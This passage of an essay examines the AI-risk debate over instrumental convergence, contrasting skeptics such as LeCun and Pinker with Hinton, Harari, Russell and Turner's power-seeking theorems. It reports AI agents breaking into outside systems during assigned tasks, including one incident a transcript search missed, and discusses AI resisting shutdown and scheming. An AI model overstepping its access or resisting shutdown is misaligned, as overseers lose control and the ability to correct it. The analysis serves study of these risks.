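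LeCun could reply that the incidents ended as he would expect: people found the faults and corrected them before a catastrophe. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it and has since tightened its test environments. Anthropic was slower. Its fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident, although the model had not tried to hide what it did.

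## Which version of the argument the skeptics were shown

LeCun's remark that the agents did what people had asked is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines have begun to want things for themselves. Some of the most famous people who warn about AI talk as if this has happened, so a skeptic who argues against a survival instinct may be answering the version of the argument he heard. Whether that excuses him depends on what else he could have read at the time.

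### "They want to survive like we do"

Hinton has presented both versions of the argument. In his London lecture of July 2025, he said that a chatbot didn't want to be shut down and concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do", according to Quanta Magazine. Jin and Qian (2025) reported in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* that he told a Shanghai audience the same month that AI agents will want two things: the "first is to survive" and the second is to achieve the goals people assign. Anyone who heard only these remarks would reasonably think he meant a built-in drive.

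Hinton gave the better argument in his reply to Quanta, where he argued that an agent would seek to survive in order to achieve the goals people give it. His claim is still broader than Bostrom's, because Hinton applies it to "any sufficiently intelligent agent", while Bostrom applies it to many agents and lists exceptions.

By September 2026, Hinton was using the careful version in public. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. He said a moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, but a "really smart" one would realize that people wanted a better world to live in. Mitchell made much the same point to Russell in 2019. Hinton added that today's systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them, not with human well-being, and that an AI might protect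 itself to carry out its mission. He didn't explain why a machine that understood the intended goal, and cared about achieving the goals people gave it, would pursue a different one. To explain that, he needs the claim that training can leave a machine with a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended.

Harari's version is much easier to attack. In his Davos talk of January 2026, which the World Economic Forum published as *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that four billion years of evolution have shown that anything that wants to survive learns to lie. He added that the last four years have shown that "AI agents can acquire the will to survive". He didn't derive this will from any task. He compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom a king of the Britons hired to fight the Picts and Scots. They won, noticed that the country was rich and its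 people weak and disunited, and took it for themselves.

Those mercenaries had human ambitions before anyone hired them, and LeCun and Pinker dispute that machines have anything similar. Harari also said there is "zero evidence" that AI can feel anything, so he wasn't claiming that machines fear death. But he didn't explain where their will to survive comes from, so the argument from evolution is a good reply to him.

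But LeCun, Zador and Pinker first made this point years before these speeches, so they can't have been replying to him at the time. Films and newspapers had already spread a similar idea. Bengio acknowledged this in the 2019 thread, where he called the technical problem "quite different from the terminator scenarios" that some people in the media were promoting.

### What a skeptic could have read

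The better versions appeared over almost two decades.

- By 2014, Omohundro's paper, Bostrom's article and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* were all in print. Anyone who looked up the argument would have found survival described as a means to other goals.
- By September 2019, when Scientific American published LeCun and Zador's article, there was also the off-switch game and a 2016 workshop paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that tried to put convergence into mathematics. The paper assumed that an agent's goals depend on resources, which a skeptic could fairly question.
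- By the end of 2019, readers had Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Its sixth chapter, "The Not-So-Great Debate", takes up the dispute over AI risk, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) called it the highlight of the book. Russell also adapted a chapter for engineers as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Turner and colleagues first posted their theorems that December.
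- By 2022, Carlsmith's report had divided the risk argument into numbered premises. It covers only advanced systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation, and it gives more than a trillion dollars of damage as an example of high-impact power-seeking. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli had also extended the theorems beyond perfect planners, to what Clark describes as a broad class of decision-makers that a change of settings can point at different goals.
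- In 2025, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and so can't choose what the systems end up wanting.

LeCun and Zador wrote their article too early to have read Russell's chapter or Turner's theorems, but the basic argument had already been in print for 11 years, and LeCun had met it more than once. In the *Vanity Fair* interview, Russell complained that people had explained it to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun quoted that interview in the thread and named the argument before replying to it. He had some reason to find Russell's killer robot exaggerated, but the paper on the off-switch game was much more restrained.

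Pinker had less excuse for answering the weaker version of the argument in 2022 than in 2018. When *Enlightenment Now* appeared in 2018, Bostrom's book was four years old, and Pinker could at least say he was replying to its most famous example. In 2020, he discussed the existential threat with Russell for about 40 minutes on the Future of Life Institute podcast, which lists *Human Compatible* among the works they referred to. So he knew the better version when he returned to the lust for domination in his 2022 exchange with Aaronson.

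Mitchell has a better record of engaging with the harder versions of the argument, whatever the weaknesses of her replies. In 2019 she responded to Russell's example of a climate machine, which is easy to answer with a point about common sense because it is unclear whether the machine misunderstands people or has a different goal. In 2021 she addressed Bostrom's orthogonality thesis by name, and in 2026 she restated the convergence argument accurately before rejecting it.

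Boudry, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote when nearly all of this material was available, and they summarize the argument fairly. Thorstad and Gallow worked directly from Bostrom's definition. Jordan has the weakest excuse for leaving out Hinton's argument about subgoals, because Hinton had repeated it in a widely reported interview the month before.

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so a skeptic who replies that nobody has shown this is answering a claim that prominent people do make. The reply doesn't answer Bostrom or Carlsmith, who claim less.

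### What the 2019 debate should have been about

Turner had not finished his theorems when the Facebook exchange took place. He reviewed the exchange about a year and a half later and thought both sides were confused. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but he also credited LeCun and Zador with asking a good question when they asked why an objective chosen by people must reward seeking power. He considered the thread historically important but didn't want newcomers to learn the subject from it.

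He wrote that nobody in the thread had realized they should be arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best course, or that the machine learns to seek power, given a particular environment and a view about which objectives the machine might have.

These probabilities can be very different. Suppose that resisting shutdown is best under 80 of 100 possible objectives, but that developers pick one of the other 20 nine times out of ten. Then there is only a 10% chance that resisting is best under the objective they pick. If training has a 50% chance of producing a machine that takes the best course, and otherwise produces one that leaves the switch alone, the probability that the machine resists falls to 5%. Resistance could therefore be optimal for most objectives, as Russell says, and still be rare, as LeCun says.

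Turner was a little hard on Zador, who did raise a question about probability when he said killing all humans would almost never be optimal. But Zador was varying the robot's circumstances, such as how well armed other robots might be, while Turner wanted to hold those fixed and vary the robot's goals. Zador also asked about killing everyone, which is optimal much less often than protecting an off switch.

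Turner later lost confidence in how people, including himself, had used his theorems, and he added disclaimers to the original paper. The theorems assume that an agent tries to get reward. He came to think this misdescribes modern training, in which reward mainly determines how strongly training reinforces what the system has just done. A robot rewarded for delivering coffee might learn a habit of carrying cups to people without seeking the reward itself.

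Turner went much further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). He worried that activists and lobbyists in Washington were using unsound arguments to ask for policies. He wrote that the mistake about reward had misdirected thousands of hours of his own work, and called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them. He mainly criticized the counting argument for scheming, which Belrose and Pope also attacked. He thinks this argument provides almost no evidence about what training will do.

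The theorems are still true, and Turner still thought they were relevant to agents that choose actions for their consequences, but he withdrew the inference from them to trained language models. He still worried about people turning language models into agents and telling them to complete large projects. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were carrying out tasks that people had given them.

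### A proof about one robot

Turner's doubts also bear on Russell's remark that his point "cannot be addressed". Nobody can refute Russell's proof about the coffee robot, and that one counterexample is enough to show that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without a human drive for self-preservation. This answers LeCun, who had told the BBC that robots wouldn't be built with such drives and took that as a reason not to expect Terminator scenarios.

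A prediction about real machines requires much more. Even in the toy world, Russell's phrase "however small" is correct only if the robot loses nothing, including time, by pressing the button.

The larger gap is between the toy robot and the systems companies build. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that "goal-directed" may mean different things at different steps of the risk argument. Companies have good reasons to want systems that finish jobs, but that isn't obviously the same as wanting systems that rank every possible future by a single quantity. Systems of the second kind quickly acquire an interest in controlling everything. Russell's robot is one of these by definition, but a scheduling assistant that reliably books meetings might not be.

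Clark, who argues that there is an incentive to weaken human control, accepts this limit. He calls it "an open empirical question" whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Unlike a toy proof, Palisade's shutdown tests provide empirical evidence on that question.

Russell himself later limited his result to "the MDP as I defined it", which left his opponents free to dispute its relevance.

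### How many experts know the argument

Many AI researchers barely know the term "instrumental convergence". In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of the 1,090 he emailed. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

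The survey asked respondents how familiar they were with several concepts, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". For instrumental convergence, 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract misstates this result as only 21% having heard of the term, which leaves out everyone who had heard of it but knew little more.

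People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts statistically for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. They were also less likely to expect future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own, by 29% to 41%.

Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but worry could equally lead people to read about the subject, and safety researchers are likely both to know the term and to be worried. Suppose a survey includes ten safety researchers, all of whom know the term and one of whom thinks the risks are overstated. Of the 100 other experts surveyed, 20 know the term and 80 don't, and in each group 45% think the risks are overstated. Then 10 of the 30 people who know the term (33%)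 think the risks are overstated, compared with 45% of those who don't know it. That gap is about as large as the one Field found between the groups' views on tools, even though learning the term changed nobody's mind in this example.

Field also ran a small experiment that comes closer to testing causation. He randomly assigned participants one of four short readings, including a piece by Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not enough to show that the readings had an effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A brief passage is also a weak test of what someone would think after studying the argument properly.

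The survey itself blurs the distinction between a drive and a means. In it, 51% of experts agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument might well disagree with that statement, because Bostrom doesn't predict a drive, while someone who got the idea from films might agree with it. So the 51% figure doesn't measure how many experts accept instrumental convergence.
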